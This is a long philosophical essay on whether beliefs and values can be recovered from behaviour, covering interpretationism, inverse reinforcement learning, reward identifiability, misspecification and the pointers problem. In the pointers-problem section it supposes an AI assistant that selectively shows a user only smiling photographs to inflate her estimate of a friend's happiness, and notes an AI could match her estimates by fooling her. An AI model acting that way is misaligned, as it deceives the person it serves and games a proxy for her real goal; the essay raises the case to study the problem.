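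Richard Bradley's 1998 solution adds preferences between conditionals. A diner might rather learn that there will be white wine if there is chicken than that there will be beer if there is beef. Such preferences are common and do determine the probabilities, but choices between meals don't reveal them. If a waiter offers chicken with white wine or beef with beer, the diner's choice shows only which meal she prefers. Davidson's interpreter could offer her the conditional sentences instead. But Davidson's method for finding the logical words doesn't work for Bradley's "if", because it requires that the truth of a compound sentence depend only on the truth of its parts.

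Hattiangadi and Stefánsson think a better theorem is unlikely, though they don't claim to have ruled out every possible one. Its axioms would have to be weak enough for every believer to satisfy and strong enough to separate belief from desire. They also assume that there is a fact about which outcome Karla thinks is more likely. Someone who denies this can accept the underdetermination and say that her beliefs are indefinite to that extent.

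### Did Lewis need the theorem?

Elliott calls it a myth that Lewis's theory relies on representation theorems. Such theorems apply only to people whose preferences obey every axiom, so they fit poorly with a theory that assumes people are only rational enough to make sense. Lewis also doubted that exact numbers realistically describe anyone's beliefs. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson base their reading of Lewis on his 1974 paper, where he calls decision theory "the very core of our common-sense theory of persons". Elliott finds that this passage is one of only two where Lewis uses such mathematics without warning that it idealises.

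This is a good defence of Lewis against the charge that his theory depends entirely on Bolker's theorem. Besides choices, his interpreter considers what evidence normally produces a given state. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson anticipate this defence and object that the interpreter can't use Karla's evidence until she knows what Karla takes it to be and how plausible Karla found things beforehand. Lewis could answer that the principles of humanity limit what anybody finds plausible beforehand, and that the interpreter applies all her principles at once.

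The trade-off is harder to avoid. Putting P′ and u′ into the formula for V in Lewis's principle of fit gives V/(1 + cV), which ranks Karla's acts exactly as V does, whatever the evidence. The pessimistic and fearful readings therefore fit equally well even if the interpreter knows what Karla would do in every possible situation. Extra evidence separated the two readings of Ana because they differed on whether she preferred tea, but the two readings of Karla always imply the same preferences.

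The principles of humanity don't obviously help either, since a pessimist and somebody who dreads losing her job are both intelligible. Nor does a preference for natural properties, because neither probability function is more natural than the other. But folk psychology connects beliefs and desires with more than action. People who dread something lie awake over it, and people who thought it unlikely are surprised when it happens. Lewis's interpreter may use facts like these, but a record of choices doesn't include them.

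### What economists assume

Economists face the same problem when they try to recover people's preferences from a series of decisions, such as when to replace a car. So do computer scientists who work on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both fields and find that they use nearly the same mathematics. A person in situation s takes action a, receives a reward r(s, a), and moves to a new situation s′, which she expects with probability p(s′ | s, a). A discount factor β, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value of an action is

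Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β · Σ p(s′ | s, a) · V(s′),

where V(s′) is the value of being in situation s′ and the sum runs over all the situations that might come next. Belief and desire again enter as a product, p times V.

Behaviour reveals only differences in Q. In the standard model, the log-odds of choosing a over a′ equal Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′). Rawat and Rust consider a person with two options in each of ten situations. By their count, her behaviour provides 10 numbers, the probability that she takes the first option in each situation, while her rewards, beliefs and discount factor together contain 211 unknowns.

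In an extreme example, the reward for each action is the natural logarithm of the probability that a person takes it. If a commuter carries an umbrella on 90% of cloudy mornings, she gets −0.11 for taking it and −2.30 for leaving it at home. This reward function reproduces her behaviour perfectly by treating her as someone who likes carrying an umbrella when it is cloudy. It also makes the value V of every situation exactly 0, so her beliefs drop out of the equation for Q, and any beliefs about rain fit her behaviour equally well.

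To get a definite answer, economists usually assume rational expectations, which means that a person's probabilities match the actual frequencies of events. The economist can then estimate p from what happened and treat it as known. This is a very strong form of charity, since Davidson's interpreter assumes only that a speaker is mostly right, while the economist assumes that the person has every probability right. Even then, to recover the rewards, the economist usually has to assume a value for β and the reward for one action in every situation. Rawat and Rust warn that if the assumed reward is wrong, the estimated rewards will be wrong too, even though the model fits behaviour perfectly.

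The economists' model also assumes that people never make mistakes. Each person always takes the action she considers best, and her behaviour looks random only because the economist can't see some of her reasons, which vary from day to day. In some methods of inverse reinforcement learning, the randomness represents errors instead, but only unsystematic ones.

### Tennis players who want to win

If an economist can infer what people want from their choices by assuming that their beliefs are true, it should also be possible to infer what people believe by assuming what they want. *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024) does this with professional tennis players. A server can aim to the receiver's left, right or body. The study assumes that he wants to win the service game, with a reward of 1 for winning it and 0 for losing. It then uses his choices to infer how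 likely he thinks a serve in each direction is to land in, and how likely he thinks he is to win the rally if it does.

A server's beliefs can depend on the score and on where he aimed his last two first serves, which gives 324 situations. No player serves often enough to estimate a separate belief for each one, so the economists described each server's beliefs with a formula that has 32 adjustable numbers, plus one for the size of his random lapses. They fitted this model to ten pairings of elite men on hard courts and compared the fitted beliefs with separate estimates of how often each kind of serve actually succeeded.

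The beliefs inferred from a tennis player's choices of serve direction depended heavily on how far ahead he was assumed to plan. Rafael Nadal won 78.6% of his service games against Roger Federer. If he was planning for the whole game, his choices imply beliefs so pessimistic that he would have won only 64.1% had they been true. If he was thinking only about winning the current point, they imply beliefs under which he would have won 80.7%. For Andy Murray, who won 72.1% of his service games against Novak Djokovic, the corresponding figures are 58.4% and 71.8%.

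On a standard measure that balances fit against complexity, the model in which the server plans for the point scored best in four of the ten pairings, the model in which he plans for the single serve in three, and the model in which he plans for the whole game in one. In the other two, a model that makes no assumption about the server's goals scored best. So the researchers had to decide what a server is trying to win with each stroke, even though everyone agrees that he wants to win, and his apparent beliefs changed with that decision.

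Anderson and colleagues conclude that the players choose serve directions less well than they could mainly because they misjudge their chances, not because they fail to act on what they believe. They calculate that Nadal could raise his share of service games won against Djokovic from 71% to about 92% by choosing directions better, as long as Djokovic didn't adjust. If they are right about the players' beliefs, the assumption of rational expectations fails even for experts with a lot of practice and money at stake.

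But their model makes this conclusion hard to avoid. It assumes that a server departs from his best option only through random lapses, and the fitted lapses were very small. Under that assumption, a player who mixes his serves must think the options are almost equally good. The method could therefore attribute false beliefs to a player who knew his chances but varied his serve out of habit. The estimates also don't come from choices alone. The same 32 numbers are fitted to the results of the serves as well as their directions, so the fitted beliefs are a compromise between what happened and what would make the choices sensible.

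Because chess, like tennis, has an obvious goal, Maia-3's training data is better evidence of what players believe than of what they value. Most human behaviour has no such obvious goal.

### When the goal is known and the beliefs are true

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask whether an observer who watches an agent in one environment can tell what it would do in another. They make nearly every assumption that would help the observer. The agent acts as if it had an internal causal model of the world, and it always takes the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model. The observer sees how much utility each decision produces. The agent is also grounded, which means that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions match the real probabilities in the environment where the observer watches it. Their subject is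 an AI system, but their results apply to any agent that meets these conditions.

In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Blood pressure, which can be at level 0 or level 1, also affects whether patients recover. In the original environment, 40% of patients are at level 1. All of these patients would recover on treatment 1, and half would recover on treatment 0. The AI knows this. Now suppose every patient takes a second drug that puts blood pressure at level 1. Which treatment will the AI prefer?

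The observer knows what the AI believes about the 40% who would have been at level 1 anyway. For the other 60%, the drug creates a situation that neither of them has seen, and the AI may believe anything about it. In its model, treatment 1 could cure between 40% and 100% of all patients, and treatment 0 between 20% and 80%, so the advantage of treatment 1 can be anything from −0.4 to +0.8. Bellot and colleagues write out two causal models that agree about everything in the original environment, but under the new drug treatment 1 is better in one model and treatment 0 is better in the other.

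They prove that, for changes of this kind, an observer can rule out a decision exactly when the worst outcome the observed behaviour allows for some alternative is better than the best outcome it allows for that decision. Seeing the agent in more environments narrows the range of outcomes its behaviour allows. If the agent learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, but not what, its past behaviour doesn't rule out any decision.

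Behaviour doesn't reveal some beliefs even in the original environment. For example, under one definition, an AI's decision is fair if a patient would have done equally well under it had she belonged to a different group. If utility is measured from 0 to 1, the AI's behaviour is compatible with a range of beliefs about the difference in her utility. This range always includes 0, so an observer can't conclude that the AI thinks its decision is unfair. The range is also always exactly 1 wide, so the observer can't conclude that the AI thinks the decision is even roughly fair.

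Bellot and colleagues also relax their assumptions. An agent of limited rationality might notice only utility differences above some threshold, so the observer needs a correspondingly larger gap before ruling anything out. If the AI's beliefs may be wrong by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions, the lowest possible advantage of treatment 1 falls from −0.4 to −0.55.

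The most damaging change is to the AI's goal. Suppose the AI pursues its own idea of health, which is only a proxy for the test result that the observer records. If a good test result also counts as health by the AI's standard at least 90% of the time, the lowest possible advantage of treatment 1 is −0.64. With no assumption about how the AI's standard relates to the test result, the lowest possible advantage of either treatment is −1, the minimum value. The observer then can't rule out either treatment from the AI's behaviour, even if the AI never makes a mistake and knows exactly what the treatments do to its patients.

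## Can choices show what a person wants as opposed to the mistakes they make?

When somebody does something odd, an observer can conclude either that she has an odd desire or that she made a mistake. Desires are easiest to infer when a person never makes mistakes, but even then her behaviour doesn't reveal exactly what she wants.

### A chooser who makes no mistakes

Suppose Ana knows what each of her actions leads to and always does whatever brings her the most reward over time, given her discount factor β. The observer knows all this, knows β, and sees everything she does. Doubling her rewards would leave her behaviour unchanged, so the observer can't find out their scale. Potential-based shaping, which Andrew Ng and colleagues described in 1999, would also leave it unchanged. Take any function Φ that gives a number to each situation. If action a takes Ana from situation s to situation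 s′, replace her reward R(s, a, s′) with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + β·Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

At every step, Ana's reward goes up by the Φ of the situation she enters and down by the Φ of the one she leaves. Over any course of action these changes cancel out, except for the Φ of her starting situation, which is the same whatever she does.

For example, suppose drinking a cup of tea is worth 4 to Ana and pouring it is worth nothing. With β = 0.9, pouring and then drinking is worth 0 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. Now let Φ be 4 when her cup is full and 0 otherwise. The new rewards are 3.6 for pouring, 0 for drinking, and −0.4 each time she leaves a full cup standing. Pouring and then drinking is still worth 3.6, and she behaves as before. But under these rewards, she likes pouring tea and gets nothing from drinking it.

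The reward that made the commuter seem to like carrying an umbrella is another case of shaping. It assigned each action the logarithm of its probability, r(s, a) = log π(a | s). Rawat and Rust call this the trivial estimator and show that it equals the true reward shaped with Φ = V, the value of each situation. It fits any behaviour because it only restates the behaviour as a reward.

Watching Ana in a different environment can resolve this kind of ambiguity. If her cup leaks so fast that she never gets to drink, she will stop pouring if she wants to drink tea, but carry on if she gets 3.6 from pouring itself. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that observing a person in two environments is enough to determine the rewards up to a constant, provided the person's actions have sufficiently different effects in each.

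An observer can learn more from somebody who makes mistakes, as long as the mistakes follow a known rule. If Ana always takes tea over coffee, her choices show which she prefers but not by how much. If she sometimes takes coffee by mistake, and does so more often the closer the two are in value to her, the frequency of her mistakes shows how strong her preference is. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that, under the standard formula for such mistakes, two reward functions produce the same behaviour only if they rank all possible policies in the same order. So the difficulty comes less from random error itself than from not knowing what kind of mistakes the person makes.

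### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by two things, a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is the function that turns rewards into behaviour, so it includes her skill, her biases and her false beliefs. (Here p is a planner, not a probability.) Together they produce her policy π:

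p(R) = π.

The observer is assumed to know the person's policy π completely, and so can predict what she will do in every situation. The observer still has to divide π into a planner and a reward function.

Their first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every policy. To prove this, given any reward function R and any policy π, let p be the planner that outputs π whatever the rewards are. Then p(R) = π. Ana's behaviour is therefore compatible with her wanting tea, coffee, or anything else.

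Suppose an assistant acts on Ana's behalf but makes no assumption about her planner. Whatever policy it follows, some reward function that fits her behaviour would make its shortfall at least half the worst possible shortfall. Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from earlier work by Everitt and colleagues on corrupted reward signals.

A planner that ignores rewards is a far-fetched hypothesis. Scientists usually deal with such hypotheses by preferring simpler ones, but the paper's main claim is that this doesn't work here. The argument uses three degenerate pairs of planner and reward function. R_π is the reward function that gives 1 for whatever the person does in each situation and 0 for anything else. A minus sign in front of a planner means that the planner treats every reward as its negative. For simplicity, suppose Ana always goes left.

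| Planner | Reward function | Ana, on this reading |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: outputs π whatever the rewards | 0 everywhere | She wants nothing, and goes left anyway |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | R_π | All she wants is to go left, so she does |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −R_π | She hates going left, and always does what she hates most |

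The same double negation works on a sensible pair. If p and R fit Ana's behaviour, so do −p and −R.

Reading C, on which Ana likes coffee better but chooses against her preference, is only a partial reversal of this kind. It reverses her ranking of tea and coffee but still makes either drink better than an empty cupboard. Suppose she can see tea in the left cupboard and nothing in the right. On reading A, where she likes tea better, the log-odds of her going left are 4, a probability of 98%. On reading C, they are −1 × 2 = −2, a probability of 12%. If she went left on a few such mornings, that would refute C.

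Reading A is completely reversed if tea is worth −4, coffee −2 and an empty cupboard 0, with b = −1. Ana now dislikes both drinks, tea more than coffee, and tends to choose what she dislikes. On the same morning the log-odds are −1 × −4 = 4, as in Reading A, and they also match on every other morning.

### Does simplicity help?

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a thing by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. If a planner and reward function fit Ana, applying the planner to the reward function gives her policy and takes very little extra code. So no pair that fits her can be much simpler than her policy. Each of the three degenerate pairs is also easy to write down once we have the policy. For the indifferent pair, we add an instruction to ignore the rewards, and we set all the rewards to zero. All three are therefore about as simple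 as a pair that fits her can be. Reversing a sensible pair takes only two extra minus signs, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the original.

Both results depend on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann prove them for any language in which the operations just described add at most c to a program's length, where c is small enough to be negligible. In a contrived language, the symbol 0 might stand for the sensible pair while every rival pair needed a very long program. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, and Armstrong and Mindermann's amounts to a language whose c seems intuitively low.

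Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, and they support this with informal arguments. A sensible pair has to specify every bias exactly. For example, people will pay different amounts for the same goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. In experiments from 1974, participants gave different answers about which choice in a gambling puzzle was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a sensible pair contains information that isn't in the policy.

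The paper appeared at NIPS 2018, a machine learning conference. One referee objected that the submitted draft assumed this extra complexity without justifying it, and that the results became less impressive as the constant grew. After reading the reply, the referee accepted that the assumption was plausible, and the paper now states it as a conjecture.

Without the conjecture, the proofs show that a preference for simplicity doesn't rule out the degenerate pairs, but they don't show that it favours them. Even a small c could matter, because the usual simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit of program. A pair that needs 16 more bits than its rival starts out 65,536 times less likely. But the extra bits might not count against the wrong pair, since a program that looks for the worst action is as short as one that looks for the best.

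The result also concerns only which part of a program counts as the reward function. If people pursue goals in biased ways, the shortest program that reproduces Ana's behaviour may have to compute her goals. The indifferent pair would then contain those goals in its planner, even though its reward function is zero. The theorems do not rule this out. A network trained to predict Ana might therefore develop a state that corresponds to her desire for tea, even though her behaviour is equally compatible with her having no desires.

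Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann consider counting a program's running time as well as its length, but the indifferent pair takes about as long to run as the policy. Limiting only the reward function's complexity still allows the indifferent pair, and limiting only the planner's complexity still allows the greedy pair. Requiring the planner and reward function to be equally complex excludes all three pairs, but not a mixture that uses the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in others.

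### Why more observations don't help

Observations change the odds between two hypotheses only when their probabilities differ under the two hypotheses. Everything Ana might do in any situation is equally probable under Reading A and its complete reversal, so watching her for longer or somewhere else does not change the odds. Shaped rewards, however, can predict different behaviour once the environment changes, so observations in a new environment can change the odds between them.

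The blog post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, by one of the paper's authors, compares this with a theory in which invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation could favour one theory over the other, but this does no harm because both give the same predictions. With preferences, the choice of theory matters because an AI that tried to give people what they want would act very differently depending on which theory it accepted.

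A commenter on the post suggests that an AI might conclude that a man who drinks coffee every day doesn't really want it, and drinks it only because of some limitation or mistake. The AI might equally conclude that everybody wants heroin and that not trying it is the mistake, because people who try heroin then behave as if they want it. Both theories can fit the same behaviour if each comes with a suitable account of human error.

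Evidence about what goes on inside a person could help where behaviour doesn't. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, but Bob has been betting as if his is stronger, and she decides to call. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have judged from his confidence that he will win. If we could see that she estimates her chance of winning from the cards, and that she calls when the estimate is above 50%, we would conclude that she wants the money. But we would first have to know that the quantity in her head is an estimate of her chance of winning, which raises the same question about Alice's brain as about a model, namely what makes an internal state refer to anything.

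### Normative assumptions and the principles of humanity

People often agree about what others want and when they have made a mistake. Since the theorems apply to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" that they didn't learn from observation. These include assumptions about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. An algorithm that infers preferences would need such assumptions built in.

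These sound like Lewis's principles of humanity, but they cover more. The anti-greedy pair and the complete reversal of Reading A already break Lewis's principle of fit, because on those readings Ana regularly does what she values least. The principles of humanity are needed to exclude the greedy pair, which satisfies fit because Ana always does exactly what she most wants. That pair gives her a basic desire to do, in each situation, whatever she in fact does there, which is about as gerrymandered as a desire for a long life unless one was born on a Monday. The indifferent pair also technically satisfies fit, because if Ana wants nothing, all her options are tied for best and whatever she does is optimal. To exclude it, Lewis would have to object that a person with no desires at all is unintelligible.

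Normative assumptions therefore take the place of both fit and humanity. Armstrong and Mindermann treat false beliefs as part of the planner, so they have no separate rule about what people find plausible before seeing the evidence.

For Lewis, folk psychology defines what beliefs and desires are, so an interpreter who ignored the principle of fit would no longer be talking about desire. Armstrong and Mindermann instead treat normative assumptions as something designers have to supply, and hope to find a minimal set. They compare the need for these assumptions to Hume's argument that what is the case doesn't imply what ought to be. The comparison is a little misleading, because what Ana wants is a fact about her, even if her behaviour doesn't reveal it. Calling one of her choices a mistake does involve a norm.

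### Is this a problem for interpretationists?

For an interpretationist, the charitable interpretation is the correct one, so the complete reversal of Reading A is wrong by definition, however well it predicts what Ana does. Armstrong and Mindermann come close to this view. They hope to recover a "reasonable" pair, meaning one that agrees with human judgements about rationality. Their theorems show that behaviour and simplicity don't pick out this pair, but interpretationists never claimed they would.

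The theorems rule out the version of charity on which the correct interpretation is whichever one makes a person most successful at getting what she wants. On that version, the greedy pair would always be correct, because it never attributes a mistake to anybody. An interpretationist therefore has to say something about which desires people can have, as Lewis and Williams both do. If Chalmers is right that the idea of an agent doesn't include intelligible values, interpretationists lose their most obvious reason for rejecting the greedy pair.

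The man with his coffee is a harder case. He may like coffee, or he may want to give it up but be unable to. An interpretationist would have to use charity to choose between these readings, though both are plausible for a human, and people's judgements about such cases vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. The interpretationist can look for further principles or accept that there is no definite answer.

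A model trained on Ana's choices may not represent what she wants, even if charity settles what that is. The standard reward model has a built-in planner, a formula that turns differences in score into probabilities of choice. The formula makes higher-scoring options more likely, so the model can't represent Ana as systematically choosing against her preferences. If she did, the model would give higher scores to the options she likes less. A behavioural cloning policy has no built-in planner, and nothing in its training requires it to separate wants from mistakes.

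### When the assumptions about mistakes are slightly wrong

Any practical method has to assume some planner, and that assumption will be at least slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate ask how wrong the inferred rewards can then be. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both functions rank all policies in the same order.

Some mistakes about the planner don't change how the inferred rewards rank a person's options. For example, if the observer misjudges how careless the person is, taking b to be 1 when it is 2, the inferred rewards have the wrong size but the right order.

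An error in the discount factor can be much worse. In the example of Ana's tea, if Φ is 1,000 for a full cup, pouring is worth 900 and drinking −996, which still adds up to 900 − 0.9 × 996 = 3.6. An observer who thinks β is 0.9 can't distinguish these rewards from the original ones. But if Ana's β is really 0.91, pouring and drinking with the same rewards would be worth 900 − 0.91 × 996 = −6.36, so she would do better never to pour. The observer may therefore watch someone who enjoys tea and infer rewards that, given her real discount factor, would make her avoid it.

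Skalse and Abate prove that if a method relies on any of the standard planners and is even slightly wrong about the discount factor or about how a person's actions affect the world, it can't guarantee a distance below 0.5, which they regard as very large. This is discouraging for anyone who assumes rational expectations, since people are often at least slightly wrong about what their actions will lead to.

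Small errors in recording behaviour can also mislead. Ana might go left on 50.5% of mornings if she very slightly prefers tea, and on 49.5% if she very slightly prefers coffee. An observer whose count is off by one percentage point could get her preference backwards. This counts as the largest possible error on the scale because the scale ignores how strong a preference is.

These are all worst-case results. No sensible observer would conclude that Ana gets a reward of 900 from pouring tea and −996 from drinking it. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid the worst errors, as long as the restriction doesn't exclude the true one. But a rule against strange rewards is a normative assumption, much like Lewis's ban on basic cravings for mud.

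### Learning the mistakes from data

A better model of human error should reduce these problems. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes several attempts to build one. Some researchers add known biases by hand. Evans and colleagues, for example, modelled the extra weight that psychologists have found people give to immediate rewards. Chan and colleagues (2021) used many such models from psychology and found that wrong assumptions could badly distort the inferred rewards. They also found that more accurate assumptions reduced the distortion, which is more encouraging than the worst-case theorems.

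The observer also has to know what a person's options were. If Ana's right-hand cupboard is stuck, she will take tea even if she would much rather have coffee. Skalse and Abate cite a 2020 study by Freedman and colleagues, who found that mistakes about the available options are sometimes catastrophic.

Other researchers try to learn the planner from data. Shah and colleagues pioneered this in 2019, learning the planner and the rewards in separate steps, and found considerable practical difficulties. Armstrong and Mindermann describe another method as promising. It starts with a planner that makes only random errors, then adjusts it to fit a person whose errors are systematic. This starting point makes the method less likely to end up with a planner that reverses every reward. But it relies on another normative assumption, that people are closer to rational than to anti-rational.

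When several reward functions fit the data, another option is to act cautiously. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, observe that most existing methods pick one of these functions arbitrarily and treat it as the true one. They propose making the choice whose worst-case loss across all of them is smallest. They also calculate the size of that loss, which shows how much the data leave undetermined.

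The answer still depends on how irrational a person might be. One possible assumption is that her behaviour falls short of the best possible by at most some amount t. Suppose tea and coffee are each worth between 0 and 1 to Ana, she knows where both are, and she always takes the tea. If t = 0, tea is worth between 0 and 1 more than coffee, so the safest estimate of the difference is 0.5, which can be wrong by at most 0.5. If t = 0.3, coffee might be worth up to 0.3 more than tea, so the safest estimate falls to 0.35 and could be wrong by 0.65. If t = 1, every reward function is possible, and the safest estimate is that she has no preference, which could be wrong by 1 in either direction.

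## Is there a definite human value for a representation to refer to?

Most of the difficulties so far concern finding out what Ana wants, and they matter only if she wants something definite. If she has no settled preference between tea and coffee, no state in a model can refer to one. In between, a representation of a value might refer vaguely, as the word "downtown" does. Some streets are clearly in downtown and others are clearly outside it, but for some there is no right answer.

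People who write about human values usually mean how a person ranks her options, what her brain's valuation system registers as good, or the standard she would endorse after careful reflection. These coincide for somebody who likes tea, chooses it and is content to be a tea drinker, but they differ for a smoker who always takes the cigarette, barely enjoys it and wishes he could stop.

### Values as preferences

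*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) reviews how AI alignment papers use the word "values". It finds that 82% treat preferences as a stand-in for values and 9% start from principles. Another 3% give "thick" descriptions, which tie values to the lives of the people who hold them.

If a value is a preference ordering, a model represents it correctly when it ranks the options as the person does. This target is precise as long as the person has a ranking, but *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people often may not have one. For example, someone might have to choose between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to one that offers material security but no political freedom. She may neither prefer one option nor find them equally good. If she found them equally good, a slightly higher salary in either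 country would be enough to make her prefer it, and it may well not be. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a preferential gap, and cite experiments from 2019 and 2023 in which people had such gaps. A reward model gives every option a single score, so it can only represent a gap as a tie or a slight preference.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that "preference" is a very thin concept. It can mean a disposition to choose something, a liking for it, or a judgment that it is better overall, and none of these senses includes the person's reasons. Concepts such as health, humour and beauty are thick, because they both describe and evaluate a thing. They suggest modelling a decision in stages. Somebody choosing a film might judge the candidates separately for humour and artistic merit, weigh these qualities against each other as far as she can, and then buy a ticket. On this account, she forms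 her preference between the films when she weighs the qualities, and she might weigh them differently in another mood. Her ideas of humour and artistic merit are more stable, and a representation of her values would have to capture those ideas.

The reasons behind a preference matter most when circumstances change. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, describes how American law traditionally gave landowners control of everything above their land, up to an indefinite height. After aeroplanes arrived, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. Sotala suggests that this seemed acceptable because landowners lost little and it made air travel possible. Nobody could reach that judgment from the preference for owning everything overhead alone. It also seems wrong to insist that a farmer in 1850 definitely did or didn't value control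 of the air two miles up.

### Values as states of the brain

Sotala suggests that human values are concepts in a person's mind that group together situations in which she has been rewarded, and that she comes to value these concepts for their own sake. The brain would record their value at least partly as pleasant or unpleasant feeling.

A value of this kind exists whether or not anybody interprets the person correctly. A model's state might refer to it through a causal link, much as people referred to water before they knew its chemistry. But the brain contains more than one candidate for this value, because wanting something and liking it depend on different neural processes, and some interventions suppress one without the other. As a preliminary conjecture, Sotala favours liking, because wanting without liking resembles an unwelcome compulsion. This choice depends on a view about which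 states matter to people, so brain scans alone couldn't justify it.

In *Evidentialism about Reward*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026) proposes that reward signals are evidence that helps the brain to estimate what he calls basic value, a quantity that regulates how strongly a person is motivated. Light on the retina similarly helps the brain to estimate how far away an object is, but the estimate is about distance and not about the light. He thinks that two other accounts of reward face problems. If people ultimately pursue the signals that food, sex and the avoidance of injury produce, then love and science are only means to those signals, and the best life would consist of pressing a button that triggers them. If reward is instead the achievement of goals a person has acquired, we need to explain how she acquired them, and learning a goal seems to require an earlier goal to learn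 by.

He imagines Kurt, who spends his life pursuing holiness. We could explain everything Kurt does even if holiness doesn't exist. If it doesn't, a model's state could still refer to Kurt's valuing of holiness, which is a fact about his mind, but not to holiness itself.

The 2023 essay *Computational anatomy of human values* locates values mainly in the web of associations among a person's verbal concepts, which culture and personal history shape more than basic rewards do. If so, a record of wordless choices is a poor source of information about them.

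### The pointers problem

Kurt is an extreme case of a difficulty that arises for nearly everything people care about. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth explains it using an idealised person who has a model of the world and maximises expected utility. Most of what she cares about is hidden, meaning that she infers it rather than observing it directly. Wentworth's example is a smiling face that is really a rictus grin.

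Suppose Ana wants her friend Tom to be happy. She can see whether he smiles, but has to infer whether he is happy. She thinks there is a 70% chance that he is, and that he smiles in 90% of photographs when he is happy and 40% when he isn't. Seeing a smile raises her estimate to

(0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4) = 0.84,

and seeing no smile lowers it to 0.28. Let her utility be 1 if Tom is happy and 0 if he isn't, so that her expected utility equals her estimate.

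Suppose an AI assistant tries to please Ana by raising her estimate. It could send her only the photographs in which Tom smiles. If she judges each photograph on its own and doesn't know about the selection, her average estimate rises from 0.70 to 0.84, but Tom is as happy as before. Ana would object if she found out, because she wants Tom to be happy. Her utility depends on his happiness even if she never learns the truth.

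So the assistant needs a representation of Tom's happiness itself, rather than of his smiles or Ana's estimate. But "happiness" is a variable in Ana's picture of the world. The pointers problem is to say what that variable corresponds to, if anything, in the world or in the assistant's own picture. The assistant may keep track of Tom's sleep, hormones and passing moods without having any single variable that matches Ana's, so the thing she cares about may have no definition in its picture. It could adopt her picture instead, but it would then inherit her mistakes.

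Sometimes a variable that a person cares about corresponds to nothing in the world, as in Wentworth's example of somebody who wants ghosts to be happy. Other variables, such as trees, clearly do correspond to something. Even an alien with a very different picture of the world could notice that trees form a repeating pattern, because examining one tree tells you a lot about the next. Wentworth doesn't offer a general rule for telling which variables correspond to something real.

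### Useful fictions

In *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, Abram Demski (2021) points out that people introduce hidden variables for two different reasons. They may want to make predictions simpler or quicker without making them worse, or they may believe there is an extra fact that could have been different even if everything else had stayed the same.

According to Demski, many psychologists believe that depression is a set of problems, such as low mood, poor sleep and loss of interest, that strongly reinforce one another. People usually talk about it as a single condition that causes these problems. More generally, VanderWeele (2024) challenges the common assumption that when answers to a psychological questionnaire vary together, a single underlying quantity must be causing them.

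If depression is only a convenient summary, a model can still refer to it, but less exactly than its users may think. Somebody with every symptom is depressed and somebody with none isn't, but for a person in between, there may be no further fact about whether she is depressed once we know all about her sleep, mood and interests. The same may be true of Tom's happiness.

Demski allows that the person's own estimate may not be the best available. A patient can trust a psychiatrist's judgment of how depressed she is over her own, because she believes the psychiatrist understands depression better. Similarly, Ana could come to believe that an AI tracks Tom's happiness better than she can. Demski cares that the AI's estimates follow the truth by Ana's standards. If the AI aimed only to agree with her estimates, it could succeed by fooling her.

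### What a person would endorse

Demski also develops Wentworth's example of a woman whose whole morality rests on keeping her ancestors' ghosts happy. This is why she is honest, works hard and doesn't murder her relatives. Then she learns that there are no ghosts. She might keep her other values and drop the explanation. She might discard everything that the ghosts had justified and live for pleasure and dancing. Or she might try to work out which of these values she would have come to hold anyway. A good enough model of her might predict which she would do, but she wouldn't trust her own first reaction and would want to think it through.

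One reply is to define a person's values as whatever she would conclude after thinking them through. Coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal of this type, defines human values by what people would think if they were somewhat smarter, knew more and had grown up longer together. A representation of such a value would refer to the outcome of a process that will probably never take place.

In some cases the outcome of reflection seems definite. De Font-Reaulx describes a man who smokes only because he falsely believes that it hardly affects his health. Learning the truth would change his mind, and more reflection probably wouldn't change it back. In the ghost example, different but equally careful ways of reflecting might lead to different answers, in which case there is no single standard that she "would" endorse.

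In *Goodhart: Endgame*, Charlie Steiner concludes that there are no "True Values" and that we can only compare one inferred set of values with another. He argues that models of people with clear values tend to be psychologically unrealistic. If we model people as the perfectly rational agents of economic theory, their values are very clear, but we have to treat lottery tickets and driving without a seatbelt as things they value for their own sake. A model that allows for laziness, bias and short-sightedness describes people better, but many more sets of values fit what they do.

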